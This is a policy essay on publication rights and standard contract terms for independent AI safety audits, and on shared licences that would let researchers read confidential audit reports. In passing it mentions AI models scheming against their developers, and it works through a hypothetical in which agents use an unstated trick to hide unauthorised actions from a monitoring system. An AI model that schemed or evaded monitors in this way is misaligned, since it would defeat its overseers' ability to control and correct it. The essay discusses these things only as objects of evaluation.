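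An official first signs a master agreement for the whole organisation. According to the *UBMTA Master Terms*, the Association of University Technology Managers (AUTM) keeps the signed originals and the official list of signatories. When a scientist at one signatory wants material from another, the two scientists sign an implementing letter that describes the material and commits them to the standard terms. The *UBMTA Implementing Letter* also certifies that the recipient's organisation has signed an unmodified copy, so nobody has to check the other side's version for changes. AUTM's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* explains that other organisations can sign the master agreement at any time or use stand-alone contracts based on the same terms.

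Standard terms could considerably reduce negotiation over AI audits. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. If each of them worked with the same ten evaluators, they would need 60 contracts, each of which could have a different publication clause. Under a system like the UBMTA, the 16 organisations would each sign the standard terms once and then write a short letter for each assessment. The letter would still have to specify what the evaluator may examine and for how long, but the standard terms would already settle the right to publish.

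The UBMTA has not ended negotiation. The Council on Governmental Relations (2021), an association of American research institutions, wrote that agreements with widely varying terms had proliferated even though the UBMTA and a simpler government-recommended letter were available. Research institutions were still negotiating many of them. The council was describing the agreements that cause trouble, so its observation does not show how many routine transfers the standard form handles smoothly. The 1995 notice acknowledged that the UBMTA would not suit every transfer and expressed only the hope that people would use it for most of them.

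The Council's explanation of why these contracts matter also suggests why they are hard to standardise. Money rarely changes hands, so the two sides argue over control. A researcher can usually apply to many funders, but a critical material often has only one source, and whoever holds it can insist on particular terms. An evaluator who wants to examine OpenAI's internal systems is in the same position, since only OpenAI can grant access.

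Developers also have less reason to compromise than universities do. A university that supplies a cell line this month may need one next month, so moderate terms suit it in both roles. A developer only supplies access, so it gains nothing from terms that favour the recipient.

The UBMTA's ban on modifications would therefore be its most useful feature to copy. If developers could amend the standard terms in private, readers would have to find out what each contract contained. With an unmodified text and a public list of signatories, readers could see at once which developers had accepted the right to publish.

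### AEF-1 and the organisations that follow it

The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Unlike the UBMTA, it devotes much of its text to evaluators' conduct, including which conflicts of interest they must look for and disclose.

Requirement 5.4, for example, obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. The non-profit evaluator Transluce wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to be consistent with this requirement. The policy has separate rules for security vulnerabilities, meaning reproducible weaknesses that could soon lead to real harm and that the developer could feasibly fix, such as a prompt that defeats all of a model's safeguards. Transluce generally tells the developer about these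 first and, for systems already in public use, waits no more than 60 days before making them public. The two sides can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.

Behavioural flaws, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive users, often have no quick fix. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers, among other things, whether public knowledge of the flaw would help people choose a safer product. A developer with a flawed product is unlikely to weigh this in the same way.

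The policy is sensible, but Transluce makes an exception for binding agreements. When it has privileged access to a developer's systems, a nondisclosure agreement may prevent it from following its rules, and it promises only to keep to their spirit as far as the agreement allows. The rules are therefore less reliable for work inside a company, where outside researchers have no other source of information, than for tests of public products, which Transluce could publish anyway.

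Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company they are evaluating, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the rules are lenient about family and friends. To show how these gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under evaluation and offers him a better-paid job while he is working on the report.

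Better drafting could close most of these gaps. For instance, a standard could cover jobs held in the previous two years and bar anyone negotiating for a job with the company. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that wants to be invited to examine the next model has a reason to judge this one leniently, even if it has no financial tie to the developer. Longer contracts would weaken that incentive. If a developer promised two years of access whatever the findings, the evaluator could criticise it freely for most of that time, though perhaps less so in the last few months.

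The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) cites early adoption of AEF-1 by three evaluators, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Their adoption gives readers some assurance about how they work, but it can't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to let them publish. For AEF-1 to serve as a standard contract, the developers would have to sign it too.

### The Forum's five conditions

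The Forum's open letter appeared on 18 September 2026, days after the chief executives of several developers called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from stronger terms, though many do not.

They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings.
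2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to release their evidence to the public.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue in such cases.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

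The third condition matters most to outside researchers. The signatories would allow redactions only through "a time-limited redaction process" that protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. A developer would have to connect each redaction to one of these interests, which do not include avoiding embarrassment or protecting the share price. It would therefore have less control over the report than under a general right of approval.

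The time limit could be more ambitious. The signatories' wording limits how long the process can take, so a developer could not delay a report indefinitely by continuing to ask for changes. It does not clearly limit how long redactions last, and a passage removed within the permitted time could stay secret forever. Redactions could reasonably expire too, because most technical secrets in AI lose their value quickly.

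Developers could stretch intellectual property further than any other ground for redaction. Anthropic could probably have described much of what it cut from METR's November assessment as intellectual property. The signatories limited this ground to "critical interests", but if the developer decides what is critical, the list of permitted grounds changes very little.

### OpenAI's principles and Apollo Research's

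OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published principles for outside assessments within eight days of each other, and they agree on a good deal. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine its "safety claims", which are specific, testable statements about a model's safety. Each claim should state its assumptions, the risks and circumstances it covers, and where it stops applying. OpenAI would combine these claims into a "safety case", a structured argument that it is managing an activity's risks adequately.

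In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research also proposes to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. It concentrates on scheming, in which an AI model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

Organising an assessment around a developer's claims should make it easier to publish. Suppose a developer has publicly claimed that its monitoring system catches at least 90% of unauthorised actions by its AI agents. An evaluator can report whether the evidence supports this claim without describing how the system works. The developer might still want to hide the evidence, but it would have trouble arguing that the verdict on a public claim was a trade secret. But the developer chooses which claims to make, and an evaluator that examined only those claims could miss the most serious problem. The evaluator therefore also needs the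 right to report on matters that the developer left out.

The two organisations differ more on publication. Apollo wants public reporting to be central to the assessments. OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it and allow them to request redactions, which leaves open what happens if the evaluator refuses. But under its own norms for publishing and security, Apollo also limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical, because some of its research could be dangerous if misused.

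OpenAI's terms seem to have become more open since 2025, when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. At the time, evaluators who tested a released model on their own could publish freely, but results from pre-release tests were under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. A right to request redactions is weaker than a right of approval, but Reuters later reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was still seeking significant control over publication.

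The first contracts under the new principles began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the assessors. It sets out common protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and the period before publication, so OpenAI has begun to standardise terms across its own evaluators.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI with defined limits on access. If OpenAI kept the team out of a system, Apollo could tell readers that it had not assessed that system, so they would not assume it had found no problems there.

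That right already looks useful, because people disagree about how much access the evaluators have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. If all four evaluators could explain their limits in public, outsiders could settle much of this argument by reading the reports.

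Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend continuous assessments, with detailed reports published at least once a quarter. A fixed schedule gives readers more recent findings and makes a missing report easy to notice.

### A model publication clause

These proposals contain most of what a standard publication clause would need. Such a clause could combine the Forum's grounds for redaction, Transluce's 60 days, and the right METR had in November to say which findings depended on redacted evidence.

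1. The evaluator sends its finished report to the developer, which has 30 days to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluator publishes the report by day 45, whether or not the developer has replied.
2. If a passage would help someone exploit a weakness that the developer can fix, the evaluator holds it back until the developer has fixed the weakness or until day 60, whichever comes first.
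3. The developer may request other redactions only to protect a trade secret, the security of its systems, public safety, or private information about customers and other people. It may not redact the evaluator's conclusions, its level of confidence or its criticism of the developer.
4. The evaluator marks every redaction in the published report, gives its ground and approximate length, and states which conclusions depend on it.
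5. A reviewer, whom both sides chose before the work began, decides any request that the evaluator rejects. The reviewer also checks every redaction on which a conclusion depends. The reviewer has ten working days and may substitute less specific wording. Disputed passages stay out of the report until the decision, but the rest of it appears on time.
6. Each redaction expires after a year unless the reviewer accepts a reason to renew it.

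The most important words are "whether or not the developer has replied", because a developer with a right of approval could keep a report secret by not answering. Under this clause, a developer that replies too late loses its chance to object.

The clause limits what developers may remove, but evaluators could still withhold material themselves, sometimes with good reason. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency, but with what the UK AISI's summary calls "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but hold back test questions about biological or cyber weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing these could help criminals, and could also spoil the test because developers might train later models on the questions.

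The reviewer's automatic check in the fifth item partly answers Bak-Coleman's point about future access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may prefer not to challenge the developer, so under this clause the most important redactions go to the reviewer without a challenge. A timid evaluator could still avoid the check by falsely stating that no conclusion depended on a redaction, but that statement would be public, and a former employee or a later evaluator might contradict it.

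### One disputed finding

Suppose an evaluator tests the developer's claim that its monitoring system catches at least 90% of unauthorised actions by AI agents. The evaluator stages 200 such actions, and the system catches 154 of them, or 77%. In most of the 46 missed actions, the agent uses the same trick to hide what it is doing. In its report, the evaluator concludes that the evidence does not support the claim, gives the 77% figure, and describes the trick and the system's design.

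The developer receives the report on 1 March. On 20 March it asks the evaluator to remove all four passages, arguing that together they would help attackers and competitors. The verdict is a conclusion, so the third item of the clause protects it. The evaluator agrees to remove the design, because a competitor could copy it and readers don't need it to understand the result. It also agrees to hold back the trick while the developer works on a fix.

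The remaining dispute is over whether to publish the exact figure. The developer argues that anyone planning to misuse its agents could use it to calculate how many attempts they would need. The evaluator replies that the number is of little use to someone who doesn't know the trick, and that readers need it to judge whether the system narrowly missed 90% or failed badly. The reviewer has until 3 April to decide, and orders the evaluator to write "between 70% and 80%" for now. Readers can then see roughly how far the system fell short, and the developer discloses slightly less than it would with the exact figure.

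The evaluator publishes by 15 April, marking the design and the trick as redactions and noting that the verdict does not depend on the design. By 30 April it adds a description of the trick. If the developer could not fix the weakness in time, it would have to request an ordinary redaction on safety grounds within the first 30 days and defend it to the reviewer. The design and the exact figure become public the following year unless the developer gives the reviewer a good reason to renew the redactions.

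With a right of approval, the developer could have removed all four passages or blocked the report. If the evaluator alone had decided, readers would have got the exact figure immediately, but few developers would let an outside organisation make the final decision about their trade secrets. Both sides might accept a reviewer as a compromise, provided they can find someone with the technical knowledge to judge the passages and no stake in the result. Such people may be hard to find because the field is small.

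The clause would have helped less with METR's November assessment. A reviewer could have restored figures that revealed no method and might have replaced some redacted passages with vaguer wording. But some of the evidence may have been a genuine trade secret, so a fair reviewer would probably have left many of the redactions in place.

### What existing laws make public

A standard contract does not bind a developer that refuses to sign it. Governments could require developers by law to accept standard terms, and publishing offers a precedent, since research funders could make open access a condition of a grant. Existing rules differ in which information goes to the public and which goes to officials.

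| Rules | Status | What the public sees | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the EU's AI Act | High-level summaries | Regulators receive detailed model reports and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | State officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
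| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | Information about the developer's safety protocols | State officials receive incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | No publication among the reported commitments | A board committee at each company evaluates the auditors' reports |

The EU's Code gives officials the most detail about outside evaluations. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer that signs the Code must document external evaluations in its model report, along with the model's risks, its behaviour and the measures taken to reduce risk. The developer must also keep detailed safety records for at least ten years and report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for those affecting critical infrastructure. A regulator could use this information to challenge a developer,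 but a university researcher would see only the summary, which the developer writes.

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The last requirement should make it harder to omit evaluators from a system card. But a developer can apparently satisfy it by describing the evaluator's role, without publishing or quoting from the evaluator's report.

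The law's rules on redaction resemble parts of the model clause. A developer may remove material from these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. California therefore already requires notice of redactions, and developers there can hardly call the idea unworkable. However, the redactions do not expire, and the law has no equivalent of the reviewer, so an outsider who doubts a redaction has nobody to appeal to.

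Researchers can't easily get around this with a public-records request either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law. The exemption probably encourages developers to be franker with officials, but it rules out the kind of request that economists used to expose the price of journal bundles.

New York's law makes a similar division. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The office could learn enough to assess their claims, and its public reports might help researchers. Neither state gives evaluators a right to publish.

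Federal legislation seems unlikely soon. At the end of September 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reported that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete. In a letter to Altman that month, however, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures (Blumenthal, 2026).

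### A voluntary accord with deadlines

The White House accord temporarily took the place of a federal law. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

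The accord initially had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive a critical report a year later, show it to the board and still meet its commitments.

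Boards are a sensible first audience, since they can order changes. But directors have a duty to the company, and after reading a damaging report they may share the managers' wish to keep it private. If the board fails to resolve a serious concern, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator take it to a government body. The contract would specify which body, under what conditions, and how to handle sensitive evidence. This would protect the public better than silence, though outside researchers would still not see the findings.

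A law could fix the main weakness of standard terms by making them compulsory. It could require evaluators to mark redactions and forbid contracts that let a developer veto an evaluator's conclusions. It could leave details of the model clause, such as deadlines and the choice of reviewer, to a standard like AEF-1, which the Forum could revise more quickly than a legislature could amend a statute.

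Such a law might backfire if developers remained free to avoid outside evaluation. METR has had unusually deep access partly because Anthropic chose to give it, and a company that feared compulsory publication could invite fewer evaluators or show them less. The right to publish would then apply to fewer and less detailed reports. To prevent this, a legislature would also have to require evaluations and set a minimum level of access, which is a much bigger intervention than regulating a publication clause. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

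Until a legislature goes that far, the contracts will determine what researchers can read. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. If the pilot does fulfill them, a developer can meet the accord with contracts whose terms it largely set itself. The companies that still need an auditor by 31 December 2026 could adopt a common publication clause in their audit contracts without waiting for a law, though none of their announced commitments requires them to.

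## One licence for many research institutions

Even with good standard terms, published audit reports would omit some passages. A shared licence could let outside researchers read some of them. Each developer would deposit fuller reports with a trusted host, and each university would sign one licence to read them all. This is the closest possible equivalent in AI to the reading half of a read-and-publish agreement. Drug companies already share clinical trial data in a similar way, so the contracts are workable. The harder problems are slow vetting and confidentiality rules that could stop readers from publishing what they find.

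### From deposit to publication

The best existing model is Vivli, a non-profit host for clinical trial data. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes it as a trusted neutral entity, open since July 2018. Companies contribute data under one contract with Vivli, and research institutions sign another to use the data, so the two sides never have to negotiate with each other. Technology companies have used hosts too, such as Meta, which shares some of its data through a consortium for social research, according to SOMAR, a social media archive.

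With the evaluator's consent, the developer would first deposit a fuller version of each audit report with the host when the public version came out. It could still remove passages too dangerous for any outside reader, such as working instructions for defeating a safeguard. The contract would have to cover every audit report, because a developer that could choose would leave out the worst ones. The host would also publish a catalogue, including the titles of any reports the developer had held back, so that researchers would know what they could ask for. EU law requires large platforms to give researchers catalogues of their data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS called these catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a keynote.

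Databrary's *Institutions*, a guide to a library of research data, describes an agreement that an institution signs once before authorising its own researchers. A host for audit reports could also let institutions vet their researchers, and add its own check on identity and conflicts of interest. But it should not require a research plan. The contract that Vivli (2025) uses limits researchers to the analysis in their approved plan, and the one from CSDR, a similar platform, forbids any other analysis without the drug companies' written agreement. These limits help to protect patients, but researchers may not know what is wrong with an audit report until they have read it, and the most useful discovery could be one that no plan mentioned.

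Approved researchers would read the reports on the host's system, without downloading them. RUSI lists accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among the risks of letting evaluators into a developer's systems, and readers of confidential reports would pose the same risks. RUSI's principles of need-to-know and time-bound access would also apply. For example, a biologist could have access to the chapter on biological weapons for six months without seeing the one on cyberattacks.

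Before a paper left the system, the host would check it for confidential passages. Researchers who use Vivli must submit a paper 30 days before they send it to a journal. The company that supplied the data can comment on the science, but the researcher is free to ignore those comments. If the company asks for confidential information to be deleted, the researcher must delete it.

The licence also needs penalties. A researcher who fails to report results to Vivli can't get more data until they fix the problem. The CSDR contract makes the institution liable for damage if its researchers break the access rules, and Vivli's contract requires the institution to cover the companies' losses from a serious breach. University lawyers might accept those terms for trial data but not for an AI trade secret worth $100 million. A cap on liability, perhaps $1 million, would keep universities careful without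 deterring them from signing.

Developers should also face penalties, or at least some consequence for leaving. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, a year later. A licence for audit reports could keep deposited reports available for two years after a developer withdrew, much as Wiley's German readers kept access to older articles.

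### 1,200 contracts or 206

Suppose six developers and 200 universities take part, and every university wants every developer's reports. Separate deals would require 6 × 200 = 1,200 contracts. If each developer and each university instead signs once with a common host, 206 contracts are enough. The difference shrinks quickly if fewer universities are interested.

| Demand | Separate deals | Common host |
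|---|---|---|
| 200 universities want reports from all six developers | 1,200 | 206 |
| 30 universities each want reports from two developers | 60 | 36 |
| 30 universities each want reports from one developer | 30 | 36 |

Researchers with a serious interest in these reports probably work at a few dozen universities, so the lower rows may be more accurate. The host would still be useful because researchers could compare several developers in one place.

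The count also leaves out differences in how hard contracts are to negotiate. Vivli says it negotiated its agreement extensively with the organisations that contribute data, and it doesn't let researchers change the wording. Six AI developers would have to negotiate in a similar way, and the most cautious could hold out for terms the other five would not have demanded. If five were content to review papers in ten days and the sixth insisted on 60, every reader might have to wait 60 days.

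Vivli shows that rival companies can accept common terms, which the German publishing contracts could not show. Its 59 data contributors include Roche, Bayer and Pfizer. The YODA project at Yale has had less success in attracting rivals. Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* lists over 500 trials but only two current partners, Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, which used to be part of Johnson & Johnson.

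A shared contract doesn't guarantee shared decisions about access either. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* describes a host for 42 long-running health studies. Thirty-eight of them accept its standard legal agreements, but only 28 accept its streamlined process for deciding who gets access. Contributors apparently accept standard contract terms more readily than they give up the right to refuse applicants. If 500 people applied to read audit reports and each of the six developers insisted on approving every reader, the developers would make 3,000 decisions even under a single contract, whereas a host that decided for all of them would make 500.

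### Requests, delays and papers in medicine

By 1 October 2026, Vivli (2026) had received 2,233 requests for data. It had approved 1,054 and denied 281, and researchers had withdrawn 865. Together with the requests still in progress, these add up to more than the total, so the categories overlap. Institutions had signed 1,099 data use agreements, and only 11 had fallen through. The standard contract evidently works, since a non-negotiable text could easily have deterred many universities.

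The withdrawals are more worrying, because they equal almost two-fifths of all requests and the figures don't include reasons for them. Some researchers may have found better data elsewhere, but others may have given up. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that the US National Cancer Institute approved 93% of requests for data from one large screening trial and 89% for another between 2012 and 2016. The institute ran its own system and shared its own data, so it did not have to get several companies to agree.

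Approval for access to Roche's data on Vivli usually takes two to five months, according to the data-sharing statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a cancer trial report from 2026. The wait depends partly on how many companies and studies a request involves. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports a far longer wait during an attempt to obtain data and check published results. The team asked YODA for data from three studies in May 2020, learned in March 2021 that the data had become available, and received them that October. The legal department at the team's own university was also slow to confirm the agreements.

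Vivli counts 646 publications from the data it has shared, or about six for every ten approved requests. That is a good return, given that recent projects have had little time to produce a paper. However, few of these papers may be the validations of original trial results that advocates of sharing had hoped for. Pink Sheet's *Open Trial Databases Not Widely Popular* describes an analysis by Ann Marie Navar of Duke University, who found that few requests to three large trial databases had that aim. Checking an audit report takes less work than re-analysing a trial, so AI researchers might do it more often, but a licence alone would not make them do so.

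Drug companies also share their data late. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* reports that by August 2018 researchers had asked about more than 200 Johnson & Johnson trials, and the project had found that it could make 124 available. Common reasons for refusal were that a trial had ended less than 18 months earlier or that regulators had not yet approved the product. By the time the data become available, a company may have a patent and a product on sale, but audit reports go out of date too quickly to be held back that long.

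### Security reports for customers

Technology companies have a quicker way to share a confidential audit. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on how a company protects the data it handles for its customers. The company typically gives the full report to customers and prospective customers once they sign a nondisclosure agreement. It may also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter public version that leaves out the detailed tests and their results. Each company handles its own requests, so there are no central figures on approvals or delays to compare with Vivli's. Unlike researchers, customers don't read the reports in order to write papers.

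SOC 2 sharing shows that a company can give many outsiders a full audit report without asking each for a research plan or sending each request to a committee. But the company has a strong reason to share the report, because a customer who can't see it may buy from somebody else. Researchers don't have that leverage, and they also need to discuss publicly what they read.

### Vetted access under European law

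Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers get data without relying on the company's goodwill. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give vetted researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. National regulators decide who qualifies and began taking applications in October 2025.

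Progress has been very slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, nearly a year after the procedure began, Weller said that regulators had still approved no request for non-public data, so the procedure had led to no papers.

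In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected application. They and a colleague wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven criteria. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they did not prove they were eligible researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, which made the decision. They had also said too little about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, their need for the data and what they would publish.

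Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal request that somebody could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and to see the university as the real applicant. Few researchers have easy access to all these people.

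A common licence would suit that advice, because the university would do the legal work once and reuse it for every reader. Article 40 doesn't allow this. According to Weller, researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. The EU created a shared portal for the applications, but the data isn't supplied through it, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex. Even after approval, the platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, and the two sides can go to mediation, according to the law firm Matheson.

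The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines under the DSA in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for complying with the extra obligations. Vetted researchers may then be able to request OpenAI's non-public data on ChatGPT's risks in the EU. It is unclear whether they could obtain an evaluator's report this way. Goanta and Iamnitchi had asked TikTok for internal moderation guidelines as well as data on posts, but the rejection of their request doesn't settle whether researchers can get internal documents.

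### Independent researchers, critics and rivals

Rules on who may read matter more for audit reports than for publishing, because exclusion would do more harm. The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán says in its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, that Article 40 requires researchers to be affiliated with a research organisation. Mozilla points out that the EU's definition of a research organisation may exclude groups that also do advocacy, which are more likely to study AI's effects on society. The affiliation requirement would also exclude a retired professor or a journalist with the right expertise.

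Hosts prefer universities because a university can discipline a researcher and pay for a breach. An independent researcher could use a university's licence instead of signing a separate one. The university could let the researcher read audit reports in a supervised room, after the same checks its own staff go through, just as German libraries could let the public read Wiley's journals at designated terminals. The researcher would have to travel, and the university would have to accept some risk for a stranger, so the host should pay a few universities to offer this service.

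A developer may also refuse access to its critics. Mozilla found in 2024 that developers control access to their programmes for outside researchers, which lets them favour work that fits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. A company may keep this power even with a host. Vivli's contract allows a company to approve a method of review other than an independent panel, and in the attempt to check published results described above, Pfizer itself refused access to a study on Vivli, saying that the team's approach had insufficient scientific merit. Bayer, by contrast, takes no part in the decisions of the independent panel that reviews requests for its data, according to *Functional assessment in patients with castration-resistant prostate cancer treated with darolutamide*.

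A company shouldn't judge the merits of an attempt to check its own work, even though Pfizer may have been right about them in this case. Under a licence for audit reports, the developer could alert the host to a conflict of interest or a security risk, but the host would decide whether to grant access and could not count past criticism against an applicant. Critics who are suing the developer need a separate rule. YODA refuses requests made in pursuit of litigation, according to *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*. A host could similarly prohibit using the reports in litigation without banning the people involved in it. A professor who had testified against OpenAI could then read the reports for research but not use them in court, where a judge can order disclosure anyway.

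The licence should also protect readers from the developer's terms of service. A researcher who reads that a safeguard works may want to test it on the public version of the model. Mozilla found that developers can use their terms of service to suspend researchers who run such tests, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. A researcher who lost an account this way could no longer check the report. The licence could therefore override any term of service that forbids good-faith testing or public criticism, and send disputes to the host.

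People who work for a rival developer should not get access, and this is the easiest of these exclusions to defend. Article 40 likewise requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests. The exclusion is hard to apply, though, because AI researchers often consult for companies or hold joint posts with them. A licence could require readers to declare any paid work for a developer and to give up access once they start negotiating for a job with one, although they would still remember what they had read.

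Developers could therefore reasonably keep their most valuable training methods out of the deposit. The licence would work better for information that could harm the public or embarrass an individual but would be of little use to a competitor. For instance, a social scientist could use the unpublished questions in Anthropic's staff survey to judge whether the survey supported its conclusion, while a competitor would gain almost nothing from them.

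### A finding the reader cannot publish

An evaluator might publicly report that a model's safeguards blocked 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 95%, but keep the requests confidential. A researcher who reads the full version could see that 600 of the requests are slight variations on the same 20 questions, and that the safeguards blocked all 600. The safeguards missed 50 of the other 400, a failure rate of 12.5% instead of 5%.

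The researcher could explain this without quoting any requests. Under a clause copied unchanged from Vivli's, though, the developer could probably stop the paper. Vivli's definition of confidential information includes reports that a company has supplied, and the researcher must delete such information when asked. This does limited harm in medicine, because researchers there use the data to produce new results. Here the report is the object of study, so almost anything the researcher wrote about its unpublished parts would count as confidential, and the developer could block criticism by having it deleted.

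An independent reviewer should decide instead, as in the model clause for evaluators' own reports. Here the reviewer would let the researcher publish both percentages and the number of repeated questions, but not the questions. Journal referees would need to verify the claim, so the host could give them temporary access to the same pages. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry about this problem for sensitive platform data, which the research team can't share with anyone else, and suggest that such work may need new forms of peer review and publication.

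Sometimes the reviewer will have to refuse publication, for example if explaining the mistake would reveal how to defeat the safeguard. The researcher could then send a confidential memo to the developer, the evaluator and a government body, and the host could add a public note warning people not to rely on the 95% figure because a reader disputes it. The researcher would have much less to show for the work than a published paper, which would deter academics who need publications to get a job.

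Researchers should report urgent dangers faster than other findings. Researchers who use Vivli must report new information about a product's risks within 24 hours, and the company may make it public before they do. The same rule would suit AI, because a developer should hear immediately about a serious flaw. But the developer could announce a fix first and play down the discovery, so the licence should require it to credit the researcher.

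### When a new model overtakes the report

Even the five months it can take to get access to Roche's data would be too long for many audit reports. Processing applications faster would help a little, but finishing the legal work before a report is available would help more. When the dementia platform already holds the data, it typically gives access within 24 hours of a completed agreement. If a university signed the licence in January and its researchers passed their checks in February, they could open a report on the day it was deposited in June.

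Readers also need to know how much of an old report still applies. When a SOC 2 report no longer covers the current date, companies often send customers a "bridge letter", in which management states whether its controls have changed since the audit. An AI developer could add a similar note to a deposited report after each new release, explaining which tests it had repeated and which safeguards it had replaced. Readers would need to check the note's claims, since the developer would write it itself.

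### Would developers publish less?

The most serious objection to a restricted licence is that it could weaken pressure for open publication. A developer could shorten its public reports and answer complaints by pointing out that hundreds of universities can read the full versions. The academics best placed to object would already have access, and journalists and the general public would be worse off.

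Some evidence supports this worry. Wu and colleagues found that the agreements in publishing partly displaced free manuscripts in repositories. SOC 2 reports are another reason for concern, because the customers who could demand more openness can get the full report privately, while everyone else gets at most a summary.

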